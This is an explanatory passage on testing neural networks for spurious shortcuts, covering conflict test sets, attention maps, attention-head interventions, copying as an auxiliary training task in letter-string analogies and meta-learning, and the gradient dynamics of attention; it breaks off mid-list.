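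The most direct way to test whether a trained network relies on a spurious feature is to measure its accuracy when that feature points to the wrong answer. Suppose a test set has 950 typical cases, where the core and spurious features agree, and 50 conflicting ones. A network gets 98% of the typical cases right (931) and 40% of the conflicting ones (20). Its average accuracy is 95.1% (951 out of 1,000), but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is only 40%.

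A second network that got 94% right in both groups would have lower average accuracy but much higher worst-group accuracy. Researchers usually define one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

The worst group is often small, which makes its measured accuracy imprecise. If a network scores 40% on 50 conflicting cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. On a yes-or-no question, that range includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the test couldn't distinguish a network misled by the spurious feature from one guessing at random. With 500 cases, the range would be 36% to 44%.

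Researchers therefore often build a *conflict test set*, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer in most or all cases. Examples include the images with the reversed artificial mark and the set of coloured digits in which colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

To build a test with conflicting cases, somebody has to know which feature to reverse. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) also points out that such tests can reveal which subgroups a network does worse on, but not which region of the image is responsible. The conflicting cases may also be harder for some other reason, for instance because cows photographed on beaches might be further from the camera. Comparing each case with an altered copy of itself avoids this last problem.

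### Replacing one element at a time

In a replacement test, the researcher changes one element of the input and leaves everything else the same. If the answer changes consistently, that element must be the cause. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 study by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, in which teams of language models judged how urgently emergency patients needed care. The teams received descriptions that were identical except that one said "male" and the other "Black male". Adding "Black" made the decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and did not change it in the other three.

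In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used replacement to build a conflict test set. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of short extracts from film reviews on IMDb. They picked two actors arbitrarily and planted the name of one, the "Good" actor, only in positive training reviews and the name of the other, the "Bad" actor, only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

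For the test, they took about 10,000 new reviews and made three versions of each, one with the original actor's name, one with the Good actor's and one with the Bad actor's. The replacement actor always had the same gender as the original, so the pronouns still made sense. The table gives the average accuracy of four trained networks.

| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
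| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Swapping in the Good actor's name more than halved accuracy on negative reviews, and worst-group accuracy was 33.4%. On average, a name that conflicted with the review's label lowered accuracy by 33.1 percentage points. The drop was 10.9 points when the planted names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and 71.6 points when they appeared in 1%, so at the higher frequency the networks got nearly all the conflicting reviews wrong. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because the names would be rare in it and agree with the label.

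Replacing a single element can miss a shortcut that is available in several places in the input. In the padded strings of Yang and colleagues, any of the 50 padding letters was enough for the shortcut, so changing one might not affect the answer. Replacement also doesn't show how the network uses an element to produce its answer.

### Reading attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight a network gives to each element of the input, often as shading over the words of a sentence. These maps are easy to produce, and people often read them as a ranking of which elements mattered most.

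Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this reading. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a decision, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the decision. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks (an older design that processes text word by word) with a single layer of attention on top.

Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and a gradient-based measure of its importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, highest on words such as "was", gave practically the same output.

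Different attention weights can produce the same output because the output is a weighted average. If three elements have values of 2, 2 and 0, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 1.8, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In a recurrent network, the vector for each word also contains information about the words around it, so several positions can contain much the same information. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation on the same reviews was 0.65.

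Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each review and bypassed the part of the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

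They then trained complete networks to give nearly the same answers as the originals while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights carried real information, they used them in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights also did better on two of the other three datasets. On the last, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well.

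Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks barely need attention. When they forced a news classifier to weight every position equally, its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network does almost as well with equal weights, its attention map can't explain much about it.

The reply answers the objection that attention weights are arbitrary, but an attention map alone still isn't sufficient evidence of a shortcut. The effect of a weight depends on the value at that position and on what later layers do with the result. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5.

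Transformers add a further difficulty because each layer mixes information between positions, so by the later layers the vector at one word may contain information from many others. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how attention also becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular words. *Attention rollout* combines the attention maps from all the layers, and its results correlate better with a model's predictions than raw attention weights do.

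Maps are most useful when researchers know in advance which elements the network needs. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) created six tasks where this is known and trained a small Llama language model on them. One task was to copy a string in reverse order. On strings like those in training, the model got 95.8% right, and 8.4% of its attention, measured by rollout, went to the characters it needed. On strings outside the training range, accuracy fell to 53.8% and the share of attention on the needed characters fell to 4.5%. For these strings, the share was about twice as high when the model was right as when it was wrong.

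In another task, which required keeping track of values stored in memory, the model attended more to the right elements when its answer was wrong (38%) than when it was correct (19%). Attention to the right elements therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Scattered attention doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut either, since the extra elements may have little effect on the output. Spiegel and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only when a model ignores the necessary elements completely, because it then can't be following the correct procedure.

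For image classifiers, the usual equivalent is an attribution map, which estimates how much each region contributed to the answer. Achara and colleagues compare maps from the network under test with maps from two others, one trained to predict the suspected spurious attribute and one trained on data in which that attribute is balanced. A region is probably part of a shortcut if the tested network's map resembles the attribute predictor's map there in ways that the balanced network's map doesn't explain. They found that a single dataset can contain several different shortcut patterns, which an average map would hide. They also checked the maps by masking the regions that supposedly contained the real evidence, and accuracy dropped substantially.

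### Intervening on attention heads

Masking tests a map by changing the input. Researchers can also change the attention heads and see whether the answer changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that such interventions give stronger evidence than any map. It cites 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing heavily weighted words often made little difference, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes had a drastic effect.

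The two main kinds of intervention are *ablation* and *patching*. Ablation switches a head off to test whether the network depends on it. Patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced for a different input, to test whether the head carries the difference between the two inputs. When an intervention is meant to shift attention weights, a sensible precaution, described in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), is to confirm that the weights moved before looking for a change in behaviour. Otherwise an unchanged answer might only mean that the intervention failed.

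#### Tracing the actors' names

Eshuijs and colleagues used patching to find out how the Bad actor's name made GPT-2 classify positive reviews as negative. Every head in GPT-2 adds a vector to a running total, from which the network calculates a score for each label. The researchers could therefore measure how far a head's output z favours "negative" over "positive":

LD(z) = z · (w_neg − w_pos)

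Here w_neg and w_pos are the weights that the network uses to calculate the two scores.

They ran 200 positive reviews through the network with the Bad actor's name. Then they replaced the name with a random one of the same length and gender, ran the reviews again and saved the output of every component. Finally, they reran the reviews with the Bad actor's name, each time replacing one component's output with the saved one. If this made the network favour "negative" much less, the component was part of the shortcut.

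The most important head was head 2 in layer 11, the last layer, followed by two heads in layer 10. Eshuijs and colleagues call these three *label heads*, because their output directly pushes the network towards one of the labels. The main label head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured "negative" more strongly. More patching showed that the label heads relied on information from earlier feed-forward layers, especially the first. Feed-forward layers process each position separately.

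In GPT-2, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so what is stored at the actor's name can't depend on anything the reviewer wrote afterwards. The label heads copy a verdict from there to the position where the network answers, so Eshuijs and colleagues describe the network as deciding before it has processed the whole review. The final answer still combines this verdict with evidence from the rest of the text, which is why the name didn't always determine the answer.

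To check that they had found the right components, the researchers patched the shortcut's pathway from the Bad actor's run into reviews with a random name. On positive reviews, the Bad actor's name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. The patch alone lowered it to 72.1%, which the researchers calculated as 57% of the full effect. On negative reviews, where the name helped, the patch reproduced 69% of the gain. The pathway therefore carries much of the name's influence, but some travels by other routes.

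Switching off the label heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a conflicting name from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point, so the heads contributed little else to the task. Accuracy recovered almost fully, to 81.4%, on positive reviews with the Bad actor's name, but only to 61.8% on negative reviews with the Good actor's name, compared with 73.1% for the original names. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can sometimes take over the function of those switched off.

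The finding led to a better kind of map, called *head-based token attribution*. For each word, it multiplies a head's attention weight by how much the head's output would favour one label, then adds up the results over the most influential heads. The score therefore depends on what a head reads as well as how much. The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, a standard method, but it needs only one run of the network, while LIME needs 3,000 altered copies of each input. It can still mislead when a network collects information from a whole sentence at the full stop, because the full stop then appears important.

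#### Switching off the heads that bypass "not"

The actors' names were an artificial shortcut in an old model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) found a natural one in six newer open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When asked to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model may answer "frog", because the words "frog" and "amphibian" often occur together in text.

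The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not", with one correct answer for each version. The models chose the right answer for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the model's preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, though not always far enough for the model to choose it.

To find out what was overriding the negation, Zhou and colleagues switched off all attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each position read only itself and the first token, which holds no useful information. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. These two positions already received 64–80% of the attention from the last word of the prompt, so the change was fairly mild.

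Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by between 8 and 21 percentage points. It rose from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral and from 50.5% to 67.8% in one version of Llama. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

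A finer test on Llama switched off attention at different layers. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when attention was off around layer 14, but improved when it was off around layer 17. Attention in the middle layers carries a representation of the negated idea, so "not gas", for example, promotes the word "solid". Some later heads then promote the answer that would be correct without the "not".

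Similar failures on a conflict test set can therefore have different causes. A network may never have learned to represent the core feature, or it may represent the feature and then override it. Zhou and colleagues found the second problem in the models they tested, so a copying task that only made those models represent the word "not" would probably help little.

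## Adding copying problems to the training data: the letter-string experiment

A copying task has a better chance of helping a network that has not yet learned to compare the right parts of its input. For example, in *Transformer See, Transformer Do*, Hellwig, Zuidema and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on letter-string analogies, in which the solver works out how one string of letters changed and makes the same change to another. The puzzles became learnable when the training data also included copying problems. The researchers argue that copying guided the networks to attend to the most informative parts of each puzzle. The copying problems were separate training items rather than a second output, so they help only if what the networks learn from copying carries over to the puzzles.

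### Letter-string analogies

In a letter-string puzzle, the solver is told that abc becomes abd and must say what ijk becomes. Most people answer ijl, because the last letter of abc moved one place forward in the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell used such puzzles in the 1990s to develop Copycat, a program that makes analogies. The puzzles require almost no knowledge beyond the order of the letters, so researchers can change the rule, the letters or the order itself and see which change causes errors.

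Two of the three letters in the answer, ijl, are already in the question, so a network that just repeats ijk gets two-thirds of the letters right without using the example. Current small language models have most of their difficulty with the letter that changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two open-weight models, one Gemma and one Qwen. With two worked examples, both largely solved the successor rule (abc → abd), but they had more trouble with the predecessor rule, which moves the first letter one place back (bcd → acd). After two examples of the predecessor rule, the Gemma model always got the unchanged last letter right but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

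The ordinary alphabet also appears so often in text that a language model may have memorized its order. To rule out memorization, researchers can use a permuted alphabet, in which the letters come in a new order. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on puzzles with permuted alphabets than on ordinary ones. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on several variants of these puzzles. They describe a debate in which some researchers credit language models with general abstract reasoning, while others suspect shortcuts, such as relying on similarity to the training data.

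Stevenson and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave children, adults and language models letter-string puzzles that used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or a list of symbols. The children and adults easily carried over what they knew to the unfamiliar lists, but the models did not. The first version of the study dates from 2024, so its models are several generations old. A model that fails with an unfamiliar list may also have found the right analogy, because it still has to look up each symbol's neighbours and could make its mistake there.

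### Changing the rules between training items

Hellwig and colleagues used a training method called *meta-learning for compositionality*, or MLC, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2023. In ordinary training, d always follows c, so a network can store that fact in its parameters. In MLC, such facts change from one training item, called an episode, to the next. Each episode contains worked examples and a query, and the network has to infer the current facts from the examples, using a procedure that stays the same across episodes.

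Lake and Baroni used made-up words that stand for colours. In a small episode of this kind, the examples might be:

dax → BLUE

wif → GREEN

dax fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE

The query is "wif fep", and the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN. In the next episode, dax might mean GREEN and fep might mean "repeat twice", so remembering this episode would not help.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) replicates this training and describes it in detail. The transformer has three encoder layers and three decoder layers. The encoder reads the query and all the worked examples as one string, and every position can attend to every other. The decoder then uses the encoder's output to write the answer one symbol at a time. Training used 100,000 episodes, normally with 14 worked examples and 10 queries each, and no input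 or output was longer than eight symbols. The network that Hellwig and colleagues trained on letter strings is also a three-layer encoder-decoder.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) suggests that "pretraining" would be a better name than "meta-learning" for MLC's training. In MAML, a more typical meta-learning method, a network learns each task separately by adjusting its parameters, and an outer round of training makes that learning more effective. The paper points out that MLC has only one level of learning, because it combines each task's examples and query into a single string.

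The choice of name doesn't affect the networks' performance, but the single string matters for copying. An MLC network's parameters don't change when it is given a new alphabet, so it can use the new order only by attending to the relevant letters in its input. Copying trains this kind of attention.

### What the network has to compare

OwnYourAI's *Transformer See, Transformer Do*, a consultancy's summary that shares the paper's title, describes copying items as those with an identical example and query. The table compares a copying item with an ordinary one, using the predecessor rule and an invented eight-letter alphabet.

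| | Ordinary item | Copying item |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | h c q e w z n j | h c q e w z n j |
| Example | c q e → h q e | c q e → h q e |
| Query | w z n | c q e |
| Answer | e z n | h q e |

In the ordinary item, the network has to compare c with h, the first letters on either side of the arrow. In the alphabet provided, h is one place before c. The network then has to find w, the first letter of the query, and go back one place to e. The other two letters stay the same, but the network can determine this only by comparing q with q and e with e in the example.

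To solve the copying item, the network must match the query to the left side of the example and then output the right side. It doesn't need the alphabet or the idea of a predecessor. Repeating the query fails because it gives c q e instead of h q e. The item therefore penalises an easy shortcut that gets two-thirds of the letters right. A copying problem in which abc stayed abc would reward that shortcut.

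With only one worked example, a network could solve a copying item by writing out whatever follows the arrow and ignoring the query. If every training item were like this, the network would never have to compare the query with the example. When copying items are mixed with ordinary ones, the network would get the ordinary items wrong by following this rule, so it has to make the comparison to determine whether to copy. When an item has several worked examples, the network also has to find the one that matches the query.

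### Results on new alphabets and new rules

The networks could learn the puzzles only when the training data included copying problems. Their difficulty differs somewhat from that of the cow classifier, which did well on ordinary test photographs by relying on grass. According to OwnYourAI, the improvement was on alphabets and rules that had already appeared in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that copying helps a network find a solution than that it stops a network from using a shortcut that works.

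Learning that starts late and is easily disrupted would fit other findings about analogies. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial analogy task while varying the data, the optimiser and the size of the network. The networks learned to draw analogies later than they learned to memorise facts or combine them, and learning analogies was much more sensitive to the training conditions. To draw an analogy in this study, a network had to represent the relations in the two domains in a similar way, then use attention to apply the mapping from one domain to the other.

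Hellwig and colleagues found that more varied training data also helped networks do better on new alphabets. A network trained on a single alphabet can memorise which letter follows which. But the eight letters in the example above can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and a letter's neighbours differ from one order to another. The more of these orders a network trains on, the more it would have to memorise, and none of it would help with a new order. Reading the neighbours from the input works for every order. This resembles the compression account by Marty and colleagues, in which a more complicated rule becomes worthwhile once it saves enough corrections.

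The three-layer network trained on varied data outperformed most of the frontier language models that Hellwig and colleagues tested. But it was trained almost entirely on this kind of puzzle, whereas the language models are general-purpose systems. The comparison dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

The network was less successful with new rules. It could handle some combinations of rules it had trained on, but not completely new rules. Suppose a network has learned one rule that moves the first letter back and another that moves the last letter forward. A combined rule would do both, so that in the invented alphabet c q e becomes h q w and w z n becomes e z j. A completely new rule might reverse the string, turning c q e into e q c and w z n into n z w. A person would probably find the reversal at least as easy, and it doesn't require the alphabet. A network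 can evidently learn which letters to compare without learning to recognise every relation that might hold between them.

### Removing copying from the original recipe

MLC training already included copying before the letter-string experiment. When Willkomm and colleagues replicated Lake and Baroni's training, they included an extra loss for reproducing the answers to the worked examples. Each worked example also serves as a query while the full set of examples stays in the input. In the small episode above, the network would receive "dax fep" as the query with its answer, BLUE BLUE BLUE, already in the input.

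Each episode has 14 examples and 10 queries, so 14 of the 24 answers are copies. If every answer counts equally, copying has more weight than the main task, with an auxiliary weight of λ = 14/10 = 1.4.

Willkomm and colleagues measured the effect of copying by training networks without it. They tested a transformer and an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network. The LSTM stores the worked examples in a separate memory, so it can run with or without them in the text of the query. In the table, "copied" is accuracy on queries that repeat a worked example, and "new" is accuracy on the other queries.

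| Network | Copied, with copying loss | New, with copying loss | Copied, without copying loss | New, without copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, examples in the query text | 100% | 95% | 72% | 69% |
| LSTM, examples only in memory | 98% | 25% | 7% | 5% |

Without the copying loss, the transformer got 31% of the new queries wrong, compared with 5% when the loss was included. It also got 28% wrong among the queries whose answers it could have copied from its input. The episode generator had divided the examples and queries at random, so the two sets should be equally difficult except that one had answers available to copy. The similar error rates therefore suggest that the network rarely used those answers and worked out nearly everything from scratch.

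The comparison has some weaknesses. Willkomm and colleagues trained each version only once. The full transformer made 50 passes through the training data, while the other networks normally made 25. The extra passes probably explain little of the gap, since a transformer of the same size reached 93.4% on new queries in a shorter run. A network without the copying loss also learns from fewer than half as many answers per episode, so some of the benefit could come from the extra practice rather than from copying. A fairer control would replace the copied answers with the same number of new ones.

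The LSTM's results show that a network can do well on the copying task but poorly on the main task. With the copying loss, it reproduced 98% of the worked examples but got only a quarter of the new queries right. Its memory stores one summary of each example's input and another of its output, which is enough to recognise a repeated query and retrieve the whole answer. But to solve "wif fep", a network has to take fep from one example and wif from another. When Willkomm and colleagues also put the examples into the query text, the LSTM could compare individual words, and its accuracy on new queries rose to 88%.

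The transformers adapted to a particular number of worked examples per episode, so more examples could lower accuracy even though they provide more evidence. A transformer trained with 15 examples per episode fell from 88% to 41% on new queries when the test episodes had 40 examples instead of 25. When the test episodes had five examples, a network trained with five scored 71%, and one trained with 25 scored only 25%. OwnYourAI mentions a similar decline in the letter-string networks when the number of worked examples increased.

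### The algorithm inside the letter-string network

Hellwig and colleagues also identified an algorithm that approximates the computations their network uses to solve the puzzles. OwnYourAI's summary divides the algorithm for predecessor puzzles into four steps, which would apply to the ordinary item above as follows.

| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The network assigns a role to each element | c q e is the original string, h q e is the changed one and w z n is the query |
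| Matching | It links the letters that correspond | c with h, and c with w |
| Compute transformation | It works out how the letters differ | h is one place before c |
| Apply transformation | It makes the same change to the query | One place before w is e |

To solve a copying item, the network has to identify the roles and match corresponding letters, but it can skip the calculation because the changed letter is already in the input. Copying therefore separately trains the half of the algorithm that has to work before the rest can. If the network links w with q instead of c, it will look at a letter that didn't change and leave w as it is, however well it can count backwards. According to OwnYourAI, training with copying items helped the network form *matching heads*, attention heads that link each element to the corresponding one elsewhere in the input.

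Hellwig and colleagues tested the algorithm by using it to predict the effects of intervening in the network. They found they could steer the network precisely, in the ways the algorithm predicted. OwnYourAI mentions patching the attention weights themselves.

Suppose the researchers could replace the result of the third step, "one place back", with "two places back" and change nothing else. If the algorithm is right, the network should answer q z n, because q is two places before w, rather than produce a random letter or move all three. A specific wrong answer, predicted in advance, is better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damaging almost any important part of a network makes it less accurate.

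Even so, interventions can succeed without revealing the mechanism a network uses, as in earlier research that Willkomm and colleagues cite. They also point out that such analyses have covered single tasks, such as applying one function, rather than everything a network knows about a system of rules. The four steps apply to predecessor puzzles and may not describe how the network handles the other rules.

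Models not trained specifically on such puzzles also show signs of a similar division of labour. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* looked for the attention heads that matter in letter-string puzzles and in simpler identity rules, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Both tasks involved three stages. The same two heads mattered most in the middle stage and in the final, retrieval stage, but the first stage used different heads for each task. The model seems to have a partly general procedure for applying a pattern and more specialised ways of recognising one.

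### Does the training teach rules or only familiar structures?

MLC became prominent because of an old argument about whether neural networks can think systematically. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that networks based on statistical association might do this too, but that their design doesn't guarantee it. Lake and Baroni presented MLC as evidence that the right training can make a standard network systematic.

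Willkomm and colleagues accept that the networks score well on the usual test but doubt that the test is demanding. Of its 200 sets of rules, 178 used three rule forms in a combination that had already occurred in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar form. The network therefore usually only had to assign new words and colours to a structure from its training. Accuracy also varied widely around the average. The transformer got more than 99% of the easiest queries right, but 74% of those whose outermost function joins two strings of any length.

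The researchers then changed one thing at a time. As queries grew from two words to eight, still within the range used in training, the transformer's accuracy fell steadily from 98.4% to 64.5%. Its accuracy on copied examples stayed at 99% or more, so high copying accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on the main task.

Unfamiliar rules caused a different kind of failure. A rule consists of a pattern, such as "a word followed by fep", and a result, such as "that word three times". The transformer scored 95% on new pairs of familiar patterns and results, and 96% on familiar pairs. But its accuracy on new queries was only 13–45% when the researchers moved the function word (such as "fep") to an unfamiliar position, gave it three arguments or made it ignore one of its two arguments. The examples showed these changed rules as often as familiar ones, so the network had the same amount of evidence.

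The transformer failed even to copy answers for some unfamiliar rules. Every function in training produced at least two colours. On new functions that produced only one, the transformer reproduced just 24–38% of the worked examples, even though the correct answers were in the input, and it usually added a second colour when it failed. It had learned what answers normally look like as well as how to find them, and it sometimes produced a typical-looking answer instead of the correct one. Similarly, it almost never wrote more than eight symbols, even when it only had to copy a longer answer.

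The strongest evidence comes from combinations of familiar rules. Suppose f swaps the strings on either side of it, so "a f b" gives "b a", while g keeps them in order, so "a g b" gives "a b". If f comes first in the grammar's list of rules, it divides the expression before g does. Then "a f b g c f d" gives "d b c a", because f reverses the order of the three parts "a", "b g c" and "d", while g keeps b before c.

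The transformer had seen examples that combined f and g in both orders, and it reproduced all of them. It also answered perfectly when all three functions were f. But it got every f g f query wrong. In 80.5% of cases, it gave the answer for f f f, which here would be d c b a. When the researchers asked for the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it got both right 98.8% of the time, so it could carry out each step but did not combine them. In the mirror-image case, g f g with g first in the list, it got both parts right every time but the full query right only 2.6% of the time.

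Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures instead of learning rules it can apply freely. They found similar limits in all three networks that Lake and Baroni released. One of these was trained without the human-like mistakes that Lake and Baroni added to some training answers. It also failed on the combined functions, so those mistakes can't be the cause.

Lake and Baroni had already written that MLC should work only when a new episode resembles the training episodes. That explains the failures on longer sequences and unfamiliar kinds of rule, as Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge, but not the failures on the f g f queries, whose rules and lengths were within the range of the training data. Lake and Baroni also compared their networks with people, who make mistakes too, rather than with a perfect interpreter of rules. Nobody has yet measured how well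 people do on the unfamiliar rules or on f g f, so the claim that MLC resembles human learning could still be right.

A more ambitious reply is that the networks need more practice: if they fail on combinations of three functions, the training data could include such combinations. *Compositional–ARC* (2025) gives some idea of how much practice helps. It extended MLC from words to pictures by training a small encoder-decoder transformer on transformations of two-dimensional shapes, such as shifts and rotations. The network is given examples of these transformations and has to apply them in new combinations. Willkomm and colleagues report that accuracy on combinations of three transformations was 87% when the training episodes included examples of combinations of two, and 21% when they did not.

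Supporters of MLC can take this as a success, because practice with two steps carried over to three. Willkomm and colleagues take it as a sign that the network depends on having practised combinations, and they argue that training on f g f would only add one more familiar structure. Researchers could help decide between these views by training on a wider range of combinations and checking whether the failure disappears or only moves to longer ones.

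The same check would be useful for the letter-string network, whose success with some combined rules fits either view. For each combined puzzle, researchers could also test the two changes separately, as c q e → h q e and c q e → c q w. If the network got both right but still failed on c q e → h q w, more copying problems would be unlikely to help, because the network would already be matching the right letters.

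## How copying practice builds attention that matches elements

Copying practice can help a network match letters only if its gradient moves the attention weights in a useful direction. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how a copying task can produce such a gradient when a harder task does not.

### The gradient on an attention score

An attention head's output o is the weighted average of the values vⱼ, and softmax computes the weights aⱼ from the scores sⱼ. Suppose one score, sᵢ, rises by a small amount ε. Its weight then rises by εaᵢ(1 − aᵢ). Since the weights must still add up to one, every other weight aⱼ falls by εaᵢaⱼ. Together, these changes move the output by

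εaᵢ(vᵢ − o)

The output therefore moves towards vᵢ, and it moves further if element i already has a high weight. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Multiplying the output's movement by g gives the change in the loss, so the gradient on the score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = aᵢ g · (vᵢ − o)

Gradient descent raises the score of an element if moving the output towards its value would lower the loss. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula and compares it to the "advantage" in reinforcement learning, which measures how much better an action is than the average available action.

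They also point out a feedback loop. The values change during training too, each mostly to suit the positions that attend to it most. When a head starts to attend slightly more to a helpful element, that element's value becomes more helpful and the head attends to it still more, so a small initial increase in attention can have a large effect.

### Copying one value and multiplying two

Take four positions with independent random values of +1 or −1. Attention is uniform, so every weight is 1/4, and the head's output is also the network's answer. The loss is half the squared error, ½(o − y)², where y is the correct answer, so g = o − y. The gradient on each score is then 1/4 of

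(o − y)(vᵢ − o) = ovᵢ − o² − yvᵢ + yo

Averaged over all possible values, ovᵢ and o² are both 1/4 and cancel out. Only −yvᵢ + yo remains, which depends on the task.

If the task is to copy position k, then y = v_k. The average of yo is 1/4, and the average of yvᵢ is 1 for position k and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore 1/4 × (−3/4) = −0.1875 for position k and 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625 for each of the others. Since gradient descent moves the opposite way, a step of size 1 raises the score of position k by 0.1875 and lowers each of the other scores by 0.0625. The weight on position k rises from 25% to 30%. If training repeats the average step, that weight reaches 54% after five steps and 72% after ten.

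If the task is now to multiply the values at positions 1 and 2, then y = v₁v₂. One sign alone gives no information about the product of two, so yvᵢ averages zero for every position, and so does yo. The expected gradient on every score is therefore zero, although individual examples still change the scores.

The table shows how a step of size 1 changes each score on average. In the third column, the network practises copying both factors, and the two losses are added together.

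| Score | Copy v₁ | Copy v₁ and copy v₂ | Multiply v₁ and v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | +0.1875 | +0.125 | 0 |
| s₂ | −0.0625 | +0.125 | 0 |
| s₃ | −0.0625 | −0.125 | 0 |
| s₄ | −0.0625 | −0.125 | 0 |

Copying both factors directs attention to the two positions that matter for the product, which the main task does not do. The loss is lowest when each position gets half the attention weight.

This result depends on several simplifications. The most important is the fixed read-out, the step that turns the head's output o into an answer. No weighted average of the values equals the product, so in this model even perfect attention could not solve the multiplication task. A real network can learn a better read-out. With attention split evenly between positions 1 and 2, 2o² − 1 is exactly the product. If the network already had this read-out, the multiplication task would change the scores by the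 same amounts as copying both factors, even starting from uniform attention. A network with a trainable read-out can also start learning the task without copying, because o² is weakly correlated with the product when attention is uniform. Copying may therefore save time on a task the network would eventually have learned anyway.

The model also treats the scores as free numbers and always copies from the same position. If the position varied between examples, the pushes would cancel out here too. A transformer can handle varying positions because its scores depend on the input's content.

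Finally, the push weakens as the input gets longer. With n positions it is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), which is 0.1875 for four positions and about 0.01 for a hundred.

### Plateaus before the network finds the right positions

Early in training, the main task often seems to give a small transformer's attention little direction. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), a one-layer transformer receives 16 numbers and must copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair. Because the sums are modulo 17, one number of a pair gives almost no information about the answer, much like one factor in the multiplication example.

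The network soon copied the first number correctly, but its loss then stayed almost level before dropping suddenly. During this plateau, it tended to output the same number repeatedly. But between about steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the right positions rose noticeably even though the loss barely fell.

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it to a half or a fifth lengthened it. They also gave new networks some components from a fully trained one. When given the trained embeddings and attention weights, the networks learned their other layers quickly, without a significant plateau. Trained feed-forward layers or embeddings alone did not help in this way.

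The plateau was very brief when the whole task was to copy or reverse the sequence. This fits the four-position example, but Gopalani and Hu changed attention directly and did not test copying as an auxiliary task. In the summing task, the network learned to copy the first number while it was still failing on the sums, so practice at copying one element from one place evidently doesn't teach a network to find all the others.

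### How two heads match and copy

When the position to copy from varies, a network needs to find the element by its content. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can do this. For example, if the input is k m t r m, the network should predict t as the next letter, because t followed the earlier m.

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that letter's identity. The vector at t now also contains the information that m came before it.
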